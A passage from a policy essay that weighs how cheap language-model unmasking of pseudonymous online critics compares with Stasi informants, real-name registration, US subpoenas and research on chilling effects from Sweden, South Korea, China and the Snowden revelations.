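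Counting only the people under active investigation gives a more useful comparison. If, for illustration, they made up 1% of residents, the annual cost per target would be a hundred times the figures in the table, or about $700 to $24,000. A machine search would then be roughly 200 to 24,000 times cheaper. The range is wide because uncertainties about pay, exchange rates and which staff to count compound, and a different guess about the number of targets would shift it.

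### What the price comparison leaves out

Even the low end of that range overstates how much has changed. A search yields at most the name behind an account, and as the previous section showed, a correct name can cost hundreds of dollars if few of the accounts have a match. A year of Stasi surveillance produced much more, because an informant could report what a colleague said in the canteen, who came to his birthday party and whether he had applied to leave the country. Informants could also report on people who never wrote any criticism. Language models can't find any of this unless someone puts it online or a microphone picks it up.

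Informants could also damage an opposition group from inside by starting quarrels, wasting its time or persuading it to abandon a plan. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, they were only rarely supposed to influence people or events directly, so their main job was still reporting. But a group could not know which of its members were informants. Police still need a person in the group's meetings to learn what it plans to do next, because a program that matches writing to names only identifies who wrote a text.

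In some ways a search is better than an informant. It can cover people who live abroad or have no close friends, and go back through ten years of posts. The Stasi had to suspect a critic and then recruit someone near him before it could learn much about him.

Cheap unmasking could also help the police recruit informants. In communist Poland, the secret police learned compromising facts about parishioners from corrupted priests, including some the priests had heard in confession, and used them to blackmail people into spying. In one region, the number of informants rose from 2 to 14 within two months in early 1952, according to *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2021). An officer who can prove that a teacher runs a forbidden account has similar leverage over her. If she agrees to inform, he gains a source inside her circle after only a search and a conversation.

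### An expensive system that failed in 1989

The Stasi did not save the East German regime. *The Stasi and the East German Revolution of 1989* (2010) finds that, despite its enormous powers, it failed to predict or suppress the revolution adequately. Stasi officers shared the party's ideology, and their reports gave the leadership a distorted picture of society that encouraged it to resist reform. Even during the revolution, the Stasi thought that explaining party policy more vigorously could end the discontent.

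This suggests that the leadership's problem was its unwillingness to hear bad news. A language model could summarise critical posts without sharing the party's beliefs, but officials would still choose the questions and decide which answers to pass to their superiors.

Surveillance also could not remove the causes of discontent. Suess describes the Stasi's task in the 1980s as hopeless so long as those causes remained. The economy could no longer deliver the rising living standards the party had offered in exchange for obedience, and the Soviet Union was too weak to help. Many Stasi employees understood this. By autumn 1989, when crowds were marching in Leipzig, Mielke himself supported the kind of concessions he had condemned as capitulation when Polish leaders made them eight years earlier.

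Informants may still have helped keep East Germany stable before the failure in 1989. Lichter and colleagues describe most of the 1960s and 1970s as a time of relative political stability. It is hard to say how much of this was due to the Stasi, because the Berlin Wall may also have contributed. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, and after the Wall closed the last easy route out, many of those who remained tried to make the best of the system. East Germany existed for about 40 years, and nobody can observe how long it would have lasted with a smaller secret police.

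### What spying did to trust

Lichter and colleagues instead measured the damage that informants did to relations between people. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informants where people were already hostile to the state, or where important factories stood. They needed differences in spying that had nothing to do with the residents.

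Researchers found comparable counties on either side of the borders between East Germany's administrative districts. Nearly all political decisions came from Berlin, so these neighbouring counties lived under the same laws and policies. But each Stasi district office decided for itself how to secure its territory, and some recruited informants much more eagerly than others. The government had drawn the district borders hurriedly and unsystematically in 1952, and few people felt any attachment to them.

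The researchers therefore compared neighbouring counties across these borders. Because the number of informants in a county might reflect local conditions, they predicted it from the average in the rest of the same district, which captures how keen the district office was to recruit. They then used a long-running household survey to follow East Germans, grouping them by where they lived just before the Wall fell, even if they had since moved.

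In the average county, 38 of every 10,000 residents were Stasi informants who actively spied. Counties typically differed from that average by about 14 per 10,000 (one standard deviation). An increase of that size lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 standard deviations, cut monthly income by 84 euros, and raised the share of time people spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points. People from heavily watched counties also took less interest in politics and were less likely to say they would vote. Trust was measured in 2003 and 2008, so the damage outlasted the Stasi by more than a decade.

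An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small for one person, but it could matter for a whole society, because opposition depends on many people trusting strangers at least a little. The study cannot show whether this loss of trust prevented protests under the regime, because all its outcomes date from after the regime fell. It also compares counties that had more spying with counties that had less, and no county was free of informants.

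These results are little evidence of how AI unmasking would affect trust. East Germans had reason to be wary of one another because any friend might be reporting to the Stasi. If the police use AI to identify someone from his posts, no one has betrayed him, and his friends can trust one another as much as before, provided they know how the police found him.

### Does surveillance provoke resistance?

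Research on Poland raises the possibility that surveillance can backfire. Hager and Krakowski studied 297 municipalities in Upper Silesia, an industrial region in the south, and used secret police records to count the officers in each. Only 49 municipalities had any officers between 1945 and 1989. The researchers compared the officer counts with 276 protests from 1980 to 1986 by the independent trade union Solidarność and groups close to it. They also measured quiet sabotage, using records of how little people produced during supposedly voluntary Saturday work from 1975 to 1979.

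Each additional officer was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest and 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage. The association with protest rose to 0.16 after controlling for lasting differences between municipalities and nationwide changes from year to year. The sabotage data were too sparse for the same test. But the secret police might have sent more officers to places where they expected protests, which would produce an association even if the officers didn't cause the protests.

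To deal with this problem, the researchers used the priests whom the secret police had corrupted in the regime's early years. These "spy priests" reported on their parishes and helped recruit further informants, so places that had one tended to attract more surveillance. The Catholic Church had assigned most of the priests before the programme began, usually to fill vacancies, and could not have known which of them would give in. Whether a town got a corruptible priest was therefore largely a matter of luck. Statisticians call this kind of chance variation an instrument, and use it to estimate the effect of surveillance without relying on the secret police's choice of where to send officers.

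The researchers checked that towns with spy priests did not differ from other towns in a Prussian census of 1871 or in their record of resistance before 1949. They also had to assume that the priests affected later protests only through the surveillance they brought, which is harder to accept. A parish that discovered its priest had passed on confessions might have turned against the regime for that reason alone, or it might have lost the one institution it could organise around.

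The original analysis suggested that more surveillance led to more protest and less sabotage. But it contained an error, which Hager and Krakowski (2024) corrected in a notice on *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*. The first stage of the analysis used an instrument to predict how much surveillance each place got, and the second estimated the effect of that surveillance. The researchers had included control variables such as wealth and ethnic diversity only in the first stage. With the same controls in both stages, the estimated effect of one more officer on protest fell from 0.154 to 0.038 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. The effect on sabotage became slightly stronger, going from −0.128 to −0.171.

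| Effect of one more officer, in standard deviations | Controls in first stage only | Controls in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 0.154 | 0.038 (not significant) |
| Sabotage | −0.128 | −0.171 |

The corrected estimate is too imprecise to show whether surveillance increased or reduced protest. With its margin of error, it ranges from about −0.06 to 0.14, which is compatible with a small reduction, no effect, or an increase nearly as large as the one first reported. Hager and Krakowski correctly point out that they had only 216 municipalities for this analysis and that it was one of several pieces of evidence. But they had introduced the instrument because the other statistical evidence could not rule out hidden causes. The remaining evidence that surveillance increased protest is a correlation and the testimony of dissidents. The study does not show that surveillance sparked protest,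 but it also gives no sign that Poland's secret police prevented it.

### Anger and the need to prove loyalty

Hager and Krakowski propose two ways in which surveillance could lead to protest. First, it can make people angry. In 62 testimonies by dissidents, anger was the emotion most closely associated with words about surveillance. Second, it can put people under suspicion, because anyone might be an informant, and open resistance is a convincing way to clear one's name. One dissident answered rumours that he was a spy by going on a public hunger strike. Such acts then make it easier for others to join in.

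The researchers attribute the fall in sabotage to the discipline of protest groups, which told their members to avoid illegal acts so that the police would have no excuse for violence. This explanation fits the dates poorly, because the sabotage figures end in 1979 and Solidarność began in 1980. Other dissident groups existed earlier, but people may simply have worked harder on Saturdays when an officer was nearby. If so, surveillance deterred at least one kind of resistance.

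Fear was common too. One Polish activist recalled never crossing the street on a red light because he knew the secret police were following him. Another said many people were too afraid to read underground newspapers.

### When nobody sees the watcher

People get angry about surveillance only if they know or suspect that the state is watching them. Polish communities usually found out through rumours and agents' mistakes. A program that compares public posts with public profiles can identify people without anyone following them, and if the police only store the names, those people may never find out. Reading public posts may also seem less humiliating than planting a spy in someone's family.

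This changes when the police use the names. The Polish writer Leopold Tyrmand found it highly mobilising when an officer had a thick file on his desk and knew better than Tyrmand himself what he had been doing in November. An officer with a $100 automated dossier could do the same to almost anyone. A government that keeps its unmasking secret avoids provoking anger but frightens nobody into silence. Advertising the ability may produce both anger and fear, and the Polish evidence does not show which would be stronger.

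The need to prove one's loyalty is less likely to carry over to AI unmasking, because it arises from suspicion between people who know each other. If everyone knows that software identified the critic, his friends have no reason to suspect one another, and nobody has to go on hunger strike to clear his name. The group would have one less motive for open protest but would keep more of the trust that East Germans lost.

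However, people may not know that software was responsible, because the police rarely explain how they identified someone. When a member of a small group is arrested for posts that only his friends knew he had written, the obvious explanation is that one of them told the police. The friends may then treat each other as possible informants, even though the police never recruited any of them.

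## What states could already unmask without language models

The Stasi had to recruit people to learn who its critics were. A government today can often get a critic's name from a company, because someone who opens a pseudonymous account usually leaves a phone number, a network address or a payment record. Cheap AI unmasking helps a government most when it can't get these records.

### Registration in advance

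Real-name registration requires companies to identify customers before serving them. A shop that sells SIM cards, for example, must check an identity document and record who received which number. China's Cybersecurity Law has applied the same principle to online accounts since 2017. *A Deep Dive into China's Network ID Proposal*, a guide by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists search engines, messaging, live streaming and app downloads among the services that must register their users' real names. Platforms commonly ask for a mobile number, which the phone company can trace to an identity card.

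A police officer who wants the name behind a post on Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X, needs only two lookups. A language model can help the officer decide whom to look up, but it adds little to the lookups themselves.

Some people still evade registration. A critic can borrow his grandmother's SIM card or buy an account that a stranger registered. Others get around China's internet censorship and write on foreign sites that don't require a Chinese identity card, as Program Think did on Google's blogging service.

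### China's national online identity

The Chinese government has been building its own identity service since 2023. China Media Project, a research group, dates the pilot app to June 2023 and reports that a public consultation in 2024 drew more than 17,000 comments. Six government departments then issued the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2025, according to Biometric Update's *China approves cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*. People who enrol receive a number and a digital certificate, which they can use to register with a platform without showing it an identity card. Enrolment is voluntary. The rules also require platforms to serve people equally well if they verify their identity in another way, according to Wang (2025), *New measure to ensure online safety*, in the state newspaper China Daily.

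The Ministry of Public Security's first-anniversary report (2026) counts 40 million people enrolled in the service, under 3% of the population, and about 530 connected apps and websites. These include WeChat, Weibo, Douyin and most other large platforms. Some of them also use the service to check that an account's user is the person who registered it, which would stop people from using borrowed or purchased accounts. The service may not stay optional in practice, since 25 laws, regulations and policy documents now refer to it, eight of them issued in its first year.

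The government presents the scheme as a privacy measure, and it does protect users' privacy from companies. Yangcheng Evening News (2026) explains that the number contains no personal information, and that a company with no legal need to keep identity documents receives only a yes or no. A thief who breaks into the company's database will therefore find fewer names. But the personal information is stored on a state platform that the police ministry helped to build. If that platform keeps a log of the 280 million checks it has carried out, an officer could see which sites a person uses without asking the sites.

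In November 2026, eleven government and party bodies went further with rules on distributed digital identity (Cyberspace Administration of China, 2026). The rules create a credential, recorded on a state-run blockchain, that is meant to work across platforms, regions and industries, including banking, tax, transport and customs. The police verify individual applicants, partly through the existing online identity. Registration is again voluntary. The advocacy group Chinese Human Rights Defenders (2026) warns in *China: New Digital ID Rules Deepen State Control Over Identity Online* that the scheme is likely to erode what remains of online anonymity. The immediate effect on critics is probably modest, because the police could already name the owners of most domestic accounts. The credential would mainly make it easier to connect those accounts to other parts of their owners' lives.

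### When the platform is abroad

Uganda, which Yoweri Museveni has ruled since 1986, also requires people to register SIM cards. But his critics write mostly on Facebook, X and WhatsApp, which American companies own, and a register of phone numbers doesn't show who runs a Facebook page.

One such page belonged to "Tom Voltaire Okwalinga", a pseudonymous critic with a large following. In 2015 police arrested Robert Shaka, an information-technology specialist, and accused him of writing it. He denied this, and new posts kept appearing while he was in custody. A Ugandan lawyer who said the page had defamed him then sued Facebook's Irish subsidiary in Dublin to get the author's name. In *Muwema v Facebook Ireland*, the High Court agreed to order disclosure in 2016 but refused in 2017, after hearing evidence that the author would be in danger if named.

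A government in this position can block the platform, as Uganda blocked Facebook before the election of January 2021, but this also cuts off its own supporters and doesn't identify anyone. Richer governments have tried bribing platform employees. In 2019 American prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with spying for Saudi Arabia, and said one of them had looked up more than 6,000 accounts. He left the country before they could arrest him, and a jury convicted the other in 2022. Few governments have the money or the contacts to do this, and a company that discovers a spy can cut off his access.

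A government like Uganda's could use language models to look for the author without going through Dublin or California. Thin public profiles would make the search harder, and the method has not been tested in Luganda, but Okwalinga's years of posts would provide plenty of material.

### Routes that need a starting point

Internet providers know which customer used a network address at a given moment. The police normally need the platform's log of the addresses used to sign in to an account to connect it with that customer. Without that log, the provider can see that a customer visited X but not which account he used. Mobile networks often put many customers behind one address, so the police may also need the exact second. A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another company's computers, hides the customer's address from the platform.

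Providers' records are sometimes enough on their own to identify someone. In 2013 a Harvard student sent bomb threats through Tor, a network designed to hide where traffic comes from. Investigators found him by checking who had used Tor on the university's network around that time. This worked because few people had, and it would work less well in a city where half the population uses a VPN to watch foreign television.

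Commercial data can identify the owner of an account only if the owner once used it to log in to another service. Ball includes this method in a near-future scenario and doesn't estimate how many pseudonymous accounts the data would cover. Coverage is probably best in rich countries, where people buy more online, and a careful critic can avoid being identified this way by never using the account to log in elsewhere.

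Spyware reveals almost everything on a phone, including the accounts its owner uses, but somebody has to get it onto the right phone. The police usually need a phone number to do this, which means they already have a suspect, although they can also send a malicious link to a pseudonymous account and hope the owner opens it. Spyware is also expensive, so governments keep it for people they consider important. In 2016 the New York Times reported that NSO Group, an Israeli company, charged governments $650,000 to hack ten iPhones, on top of a $500,000 setup fee.

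Seizing a phone costs much less, and an unlocked one may still be logged in to the account. The police can take phones from everyone they arrest at a demonstration, even people they don't suspect of writing anything. This method misses people who stay at home or leave their phone there, and anyone who lives abroad.

Language models can make several of these tools more useful by supplying a probable name. An officer can then find that person's phone number, install spyware or search their flat to confirm the match. These steps can also show that the name was wrong, but only after the wrong person has been searched or spied on.

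### What protects anonymous speakers in American courts

In the United States, the government usually has to ask a company for an anonymous speaker's name, and the speaker can sometimes object. Constitutional protection for anonymity goes back decades. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not force a civil rights organisation to name its members, who had faced reprisals when identified. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets.

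A speaker's protection in practice depends on who is trying to identify them. When a company or private person sues an anonymous author for libel, many state courts follow *Dendrite v. Doe*, a New Jersey decision from 2001. The plaintiff must identify the exact statements, produce evidence for the claim and try to notify the author. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the author's interest in staying anonymous.

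Prosecutors face a much lower bar. A grand jury is a panel of citizens that decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone, and prosecutors can subpoena documents in its name without showing probable cause. *Zero Evidence*, a survey of failed federal investigations from the legal publication Just Security, explains that courts presume these subpoenas reasonable. To have one cancelled for irrelevance, a challenger must prove there is "no reasonable possibility" that the material is relevant to the investigation. Speakers have sought a stricter test for prosecutors, but in 2017 a federal appeals court refused to apply one to anonymous reviewers on the employment site Glassdoor, because nobody had shown that the investigation was in bad faith.

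Federal agencies can also issue administrative subpoenas without approval from a judge or grand jury. A company may refuse to comply, and the agency must then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. A user's protection therefore depends on the company refusing, or at least telling the user in time to object.

### The demands for the names of immigration critics

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has issued more than 185,000 administrative subpoenas since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). Most of these probably have nothing to do with speech, but the ACLU of DC, a civil liberties group, counts hundreds in the past year that sought information about online critics of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency (*Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling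 Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online*, 2026).

Even mild criticism could prompt a subpoena. After a man near Philadelphia emailed a DHS official to ask for "common sense and decency" in an Afghan asylum seeker's case, the department subpoenaed Google for his details. It withdrew the subpoena after he went to court, according to the ACLU's *Department of Homeland Security Withdraws Subpoena Targeting Man Who Criticized Them* (2026).

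DHS often withdrew its demands when someone objected. The Electronic Frontier Foundation lists 15 such demands, or groups of demands, to technology companies, and DHS withdrew most of them at least in part. Google, T-Mobile and PayPal each handed over data in one case, T-Mobile on the day of the demand. The list makes users look better protected than they are, because the public mostly learns of a demand when a user challenges it or a company reports it. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*, officials told the New York Times that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some requests.

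ICE demanded the identity of a Reddit user who had commented on a post about an immigration officer in Minnesota. It made the demand under a law about imports and tariffs, and withdrew it when the user's lawyers challenged it in California. Within days, federal prosecutors in Washington issued a grand jury subpoena for much the same information. The Intercept (2026) reported that by April 2026, agents had been trying to identify the user for more than a month.

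In June, Judge James Boasberg refused to cancel that subpoena or open the proceedings to the public, according to the user's lawyers (Civil Liberties Defense Center, *CLDC Responds to Federal Court Decision*, 2026). The appeal was pending under seal in late October, when Trujillo's *Court Should Curb Abuse of Grand Jury Subpoenas Targeting Social Media Users* (2026) described a brief that several civil liberties and trade groups had filed supporting the user.

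Judges have stopped other grand jury subpoenas. Just Security counts at least 16 that courts blocked or prosecutors withdrew. Three months before the Reddit ruling, Boasberg cancelled two aimed at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because he found that they were meant to pressure its chair. In July, a judge in California barred the Justice Department from using a grand jury subpoena to get hospital records about transgender minors, after it withdrew an administrative subpoena for much the same records. These challengers were institutions, or patients whose hospitals held the records. In the Federal Reserve case, much of the evidence of bad faith came from the president's public statements. An unknown person who has insulted ICE online will rarely have such evidence.

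The broadest challenge came on 16 November 2026, when four social media users filed a class action against what prosecutors call "Investigation 18". Their filings identify 35 subpoenas and suggest there are many more. One plaintiff had written that ICE should burn to the ground, and another, a college student, had sworn at ICE and the president. Boasberg, who is also handling this case, ordered it unsealed on 25 November, gave the government until 14 December to reply and set a hearing for 6 January, according to ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026).

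Companies' choices have mattered as much as the judges' rulings. Whittaker reports that Reddit resisted four grand jury subpoenas about ICE-related posts in the first half of 2026, and that prosecutors withdrew or abandoned all four. But governments can only force a company to hand over what it has collected, and companies may soon collect more. In June 2026 Joe Mullin argued on the news site Techdirt that the KIDS Act, a child-safety bill then before Congress, would push websites to check every user's age, and that some would ask for a driving licence or passport.

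### Reading public posts needs no subpoena

All of these safeguards apply when the government asks someone else for information. An official who gives public posts to a language model does not ask anyone. No company receives a demand it could refuse. The user receives no notice and may never learn of the search, and no judge sees the case until the government uses the user's name.

American law does little to limit this. Courts generally don't treat reading what someone has published as a search, so the police don't need a warrant. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to an army programme that collected information on civilians' political activity, much of it from public sources, because the plaintiffs could show only that the programme's existence discouraged them from speaking. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people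 exercise their right to free speech, with exceptions that include records within the scope of authorised law enforcement. A person whom the government punishes for lawful speech can sue for retaliation, but must prove that the speech was the reason for the punishment.

European Union law is stricter on paper. It treats political opinions as sensitive data, which the police may process only when strictly necessary. But people lose some of this protection for information they have plainly made public, and the rules don't cover national security. The EU's AI Act prohibits building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet, but has no equivalent ban on matching people's writing. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) found that British intelligence agencies appear to use AI to make sense of large amounts of public and private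 data and to identify targets. These agencies are exempt from many of the rules that bind other public bodies, and they disclose very little.

Autocracies have privacy laws as well, but a critic can't expect a court there to enforce them against the security service.

### Where language models add the most

| Setting | Existing route to a name | What language models add |
|---|---|---|
| Strong autocracy with domestic platforms | Registration records, available to the police on request | Almost nothing on domestic platforms; a new way to find residents who write on foreign sites or use someone else's account |
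| Weak autocracy with foreign platforms | Requests that platforms can refuse, seized phones, a little spyware | A route that bypasses the platform, though thin public records and less-studied languages may limit it |
| Exiles abroad | Spyware, informants among other exiles, bribed employees | A cheap search from a distance, whose result the government can use against relatives at home |
| Democracy sliding towards autocracy | Subpoenas, which companies and users can contest | Names without notice to anyone or review by a judge |

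Language models would probably add the least in a strong autocracy if it can already name nearly everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong and a weak autocracy each have 1,000 pseudonymous critics. In the strong autocracy, 950 write on domestic platforms and 50 on foreign ones. In the weak one, 100 write on domestic platforms and 900 on foreign ones. If existing tools identify everyone on the domestic platforms and a tenth of those on the foreign platforms, 45 critics remain hidden in the strong autocracy and 810 in the weak one.

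Suppose language models find 30% of the hidden critics in the strong autocracy and 15% in the weak one. The rate could well be higher in the strong autocracy because registration gives its police a huge collection of writing whose authors are known, which Lermen and colleagues had to assemble for their tests. The police can compare a pseudonymous account on X with years of posts on Weibo by registered users. A weak autocracy has no such collection and would have to rely on what its citizens have published under their own names.

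| | Strong autocracy | Weak autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Critics whom existing tools identify | 955 | 190 |
| Critics still hidden | 45 | 810 |
| Further critics whom language models identify | about 14 | about 122 |
| Addition as a share of all critics | 1.4% | 12% |
| Addition as a share of hidden critics | 30% | 15% |

The addition is much smaller in the strong autocracy as a share of all critics, as expected, but twice as large as a share of those who were still safe. Which figure matters more depends on who the 45 are. If they are ordinary users who prefer foreign sites, losing 14 of them changes little. But people who take the trouble to evade censorship probably include many of the most determined critics, and one of them may be another Program Think.

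The technology may work best in a democracy that is sliding towards autocracy. Citizens there have spent years writing freely under their own names, so a search has plenty of text to compare with pseudonymous posts. If they are American, they also resemble the people Lermen and colleagues tested their system on.

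## Do people fall silent when they can be identified?

Unmasking can silence people the police never look up, because some will stop writing if they expect to be identified. Nobody appears to have measured how critics react to AI unmasking, and Lermen and colleagues published their results only in February 2026. But journalists, websites and governments have removed people's anonymity before, and researchers have counted what those people wrote afterwards.

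### When journalists could name a forum's users

Flashback is a Swedish discussion forum with more than a million accounts, and its rules require users to stay anonymous. On 10 September 2014, the media revealed that a group of journalists called Researchgruppen could identify people who had registered before March 2007. The journalists publicly named a handful of users who had written hateful posts. Other users who had registered before March 2007 had reason to fear being named too, while later members were safe.

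In an essay in *We are (not) anonymous* (Jansson 2018), Jansson and Emma von Essen used this cut-off to measure the effect of losing anonymity. They collected about two million posts written between January 2012 and December 2016 in the forum's sections on domestic politics, immigration and feminism. Then they compared the change in the early users' posting with the change in the later users'. This design, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affects both groups equally, such as a year with a lot of political news.

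Among the 11,159 people who posted both before and after the revelation, the exposed users wrote an average of 14.7 fewer posts each than they would have if they had followed the later users' trend. That is a drop of roughly a fifth from their earlier average of about 71 posts, with a wide margin of error from 4% to 37%. The figure covers more than two years after the news, so a scare lasting a few weeks could not have produced it. It excludes people who quit the forum for good. The number of active early users fell by 4.5 percentage points more than the number of active later users, although some early users may have come back under new accounts.

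Nearly all the fall came from people who had posted the most hate. When the researchers left out the third of users with the highest share of hateful posts, the remaining exposed users wrote about as much as before. Swedish law forbids hate speech against ethnic groups, and someone whose neighbours learn that he writes racist posts may suffer in other ways. People who had written nothing shameful had less reason to worry. In an autocracy, criticising the government gets people into trouble, so political critics there would be in a similar position to Flashback's most hateful users.

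The division into more and less hateful users is rough, because a program sorted the posts by the words they contained. In a test on posts that a person had labelled, it identified only 53 of 290 hateful ones. The measured fall in total posts doesn't depend on this program.

Exposed users also changed what they wrote about. *The Effect of Anonymity in Social Media on Fake News Sharing* (Jansson and von Essen, 2026), a later analysis of the same posts, found that these users cut their references to fake-news sites by about a quarter but referred to legitimate news as often as before. Political critics might stop writing about subjects that could get them imprisoned and keep writing about everything else. Their accounts would still look active, so a count of posts would not show the change.

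The exposure of Economics Job Market Rumors, an economists' forum, resembles AI unmasking even more closely, because outsiders used only public data. They worked out the internet addresses behind most posts from the forum's usernames. Ederer, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Jensen report in *Anonymity and Identity Online* (2024) that the site changed how it generated usernames the day after they released a summary of their work in May 2023, and again the day after they first presented it in July. They write in a footnote to *Anonymous Attention and Abuse* (2025) that the announcement "significantly changed the content and discourse" on the forum, but they give no figures because their data end in May 2023.

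Their earlier data do suggest why some people might keep writing despite the risk. Newcomers whose first thread drew more attention posted significantly more in other threads over the next three days. Critics with many readers therefore have more reason to continue than those with few.

### Real-name rules in South Korea and China

From July 2007, South Koreans had to verify their identity before posting on the country's largest websites. Other readers still saw only a nickname, but the authorities could find out who had written a post. Online libel carried up to three years in prison. AI unmasking by the police would have much the same effect, since a critic's pseudonym would still hide them from the public but not from the state.

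Cho and Kim (2012), in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, counted posts on the political board of a major web portal where people used nicknames. Over the three weeks after the law took effect, daily posts fell from 462 to 388, or 16%. At the same time of year in 2006, they had risen slightly, from 976 to 1,006. On a newspaper's forum that had shown real names all along, daily posts rose from 139 to 165, so a general loss of interest in politics is unlikely to explain the fall on the portal.

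The fall did not last, and the portal had far more posts in the six months after the law than in the six months before. But South Korea elected a president that December, and political boards get busier before elections. Posts from newcomers could have hidden a lasting decline among the people who had been writing in July.

Cho and Kim also followed individual users, but only for a month. Of the people who had posted in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after it, compared with 37% in the same period of 2006. People who had posted only once tended to stay away, while the most frequent posters took part more than before.

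Woo, Nah and Choi (2010) found a different pattern at a well-known Korean portal. Posts, replies and the number of internet addresses people posted from all fell after the law, and users deleted more of what they had written. Fewer people wrote more than five posts a day, and more wrote less than one. Cho and Kim object that this study used a small sample and covered only the ten days before the law and the ten days after it. In both studies, some people seem to have withdrawn at first, but the findings differ on whether the heaviest posters did.

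Both probably understate the effect of a real loss of anonymity. Most large Korean sites had already verified their users' identities at sign-up, so existing members had nothing new to do when the law took effect. The law reminded many of them that the state could find them, but it did little to make finding them easier.

Supporters of the law wanted it to reduce abuse, but the evidence that it did is mixed. Cho and Kim found less swearing on the portal, but Poynter (2012) reported that the country's communications regulator found only a 0.9% fall in malicious comments. South Korea dropped the rule in 2012. The rule could have made some people leave even if it didn't make people more polite. Abuse and criticism also overlap. Cho and Kim's list of slanderous expressions, which became rarer after the law, included a vulgar nickname for the president.

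China required Weibo users to register under their real names from 2012. *Assessing Censorship on Microblogs in China* (2013), by King-wa Fu and colleagues, concluded that the rule might have stopped some people from writing about social and political subjects. The effect is hard to measure because Weibo enforced the rule loosely at first and censors were deleting posts on the same subjects.

### When Weibo showed where its users were

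On 28 April 2022, Weibo began displaying every commenter's location, by province for users in China and by country for users abroad. The police could already trace most accounts through registration records, so the change mainly revealed locations to other users.

Yang and Xu (2025), in *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions*, tracked 165 government and media accounts from 18 April to 9 May. Every five minutes, their program saved the most prominent comments under each new post, capturing many before censors could delete them. They looked for a sudden change when the location tags appeared.

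| Average number of prominent comments per post | Before the tags | After the tags |
|---|---|---|
| On posts about a Chinese province, all users in China | 8.21 | 0.42 |
| The same posts, users from other provinces | 6.10 | 0.42 |
| The same posts, users from that province | 1.85 | 0.15 |
| On posts about international affairs, users abroad | 0.41 | 0.78 |

Users from other provinces, who had written a disproportionate share of the criticism, stayed away for the rest of the study. Users from the province soon returned. The government had said it wanted to deter users abroad, but they briefly commented more. People in China kept commenting on national and international subjects, including posts that drew criticism.

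Yang and Xu conclude that most people who withdrew did so because they feared other users rather than the state. After the tags appeared, replies insulting people for where they came from became much more common. In one exchange, a user from Fujian brought up the north-east's reputation for gangsters, and others replied with jibes about Fujian's reputation for fraud. Yang and Xu argue that people afraid of the police would have been most careful about criticising their own province, yet local users were the first to return.

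This explains the later days of the study better than the first ones. Local users' comments at first fell by 92%, about as much as outsiders' (93%). Some local users may have been afraid of officials at first and relaxed when nothing happened to them. The study ended less than two weeks after the change, so it can't show whether the outsiders came back too.

Ping Xu, Sirui Li and Yue Guo examined more than 160,000 comments from before and after the same change. The University of Rhode Island's *Professor Xu examines the effects of mandatory IP disclosure on online criticism* reports that users became less likely to post negative comments under posts from government-run accounts. The researchers describe this as a change in where and how people criticise, so some criticism may have moved elsewhere on the site.

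Fear of other people will matter more if everyone can use AI to unmask pseudonymous accounts. A critic who worries only about the police can ignore a nationalist neighbour or a nervous employer, but not if the neighbour can ask a consumer product such as Meta's Muse who runs the critic's account.

### News that the state is watching

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting enormous amounts of internet data. Most people had no reason to think that anyone would punish them, or even look at their data. Researchers could therefore study how people respond to learning about surveillance that is unlikely to affect them personally.

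In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising before Edward Snowden's revelations about NSA surveillance in June 2013, then fell by 20% to 30%, depending on the measure, and kept declining. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable change. But interest in terrorism had surged after the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013, so some of the decline might have happened anyway.

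Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a smaller effect in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*. They asked people to rate 282 search terms by how likely each was to get someone into trouble with the US government. Then they compared Google searches for these terms in 11 countries before and after June 2013. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent relative to the others.

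These studies are about reading, so they are a poor guide to how many critics of a government would stop writing. A blogger who stops writing gives up readers and perhaps a cause, which is a much bigger loss than skipping a Wikipedia article. But a blogger in an autocracy also has much more to fear than these readers did. The results do show that even remote and impersonal surveillance changes some people's behaviour.

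### Experiments with reminders of surveillance

In *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff asked 255 American internet users how willing they would be to comment on or share a Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State. Some had first seen a reminder that the government might monitor their online activity. The reminder mainly silenced people who believed that others disagreed with them and who also thought surveillance was justified. People who thought surveillance was unjustified did not change what they were willing to say.

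Participants who accept surveillance may generally care about staying out of trouble. If so, the experiment suggests that casual participants fall silent more easily than opponents do. It also suggests that surveillance reinforces the pressure to agree with the majority. *Privacy and the Panopticon* (2019), a later study by Stoycheff and colleagues, again found that reminders of surveillance reduced people's stated willingness to take part in lawful political activity.

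These experiments randomly assign who sees the reminder, so they can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of elections and other events. But participants only say what they would do, and they answer a few minutes after reading a short notice, so the experiments don't show how much less anyone would write over a year.

### Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong

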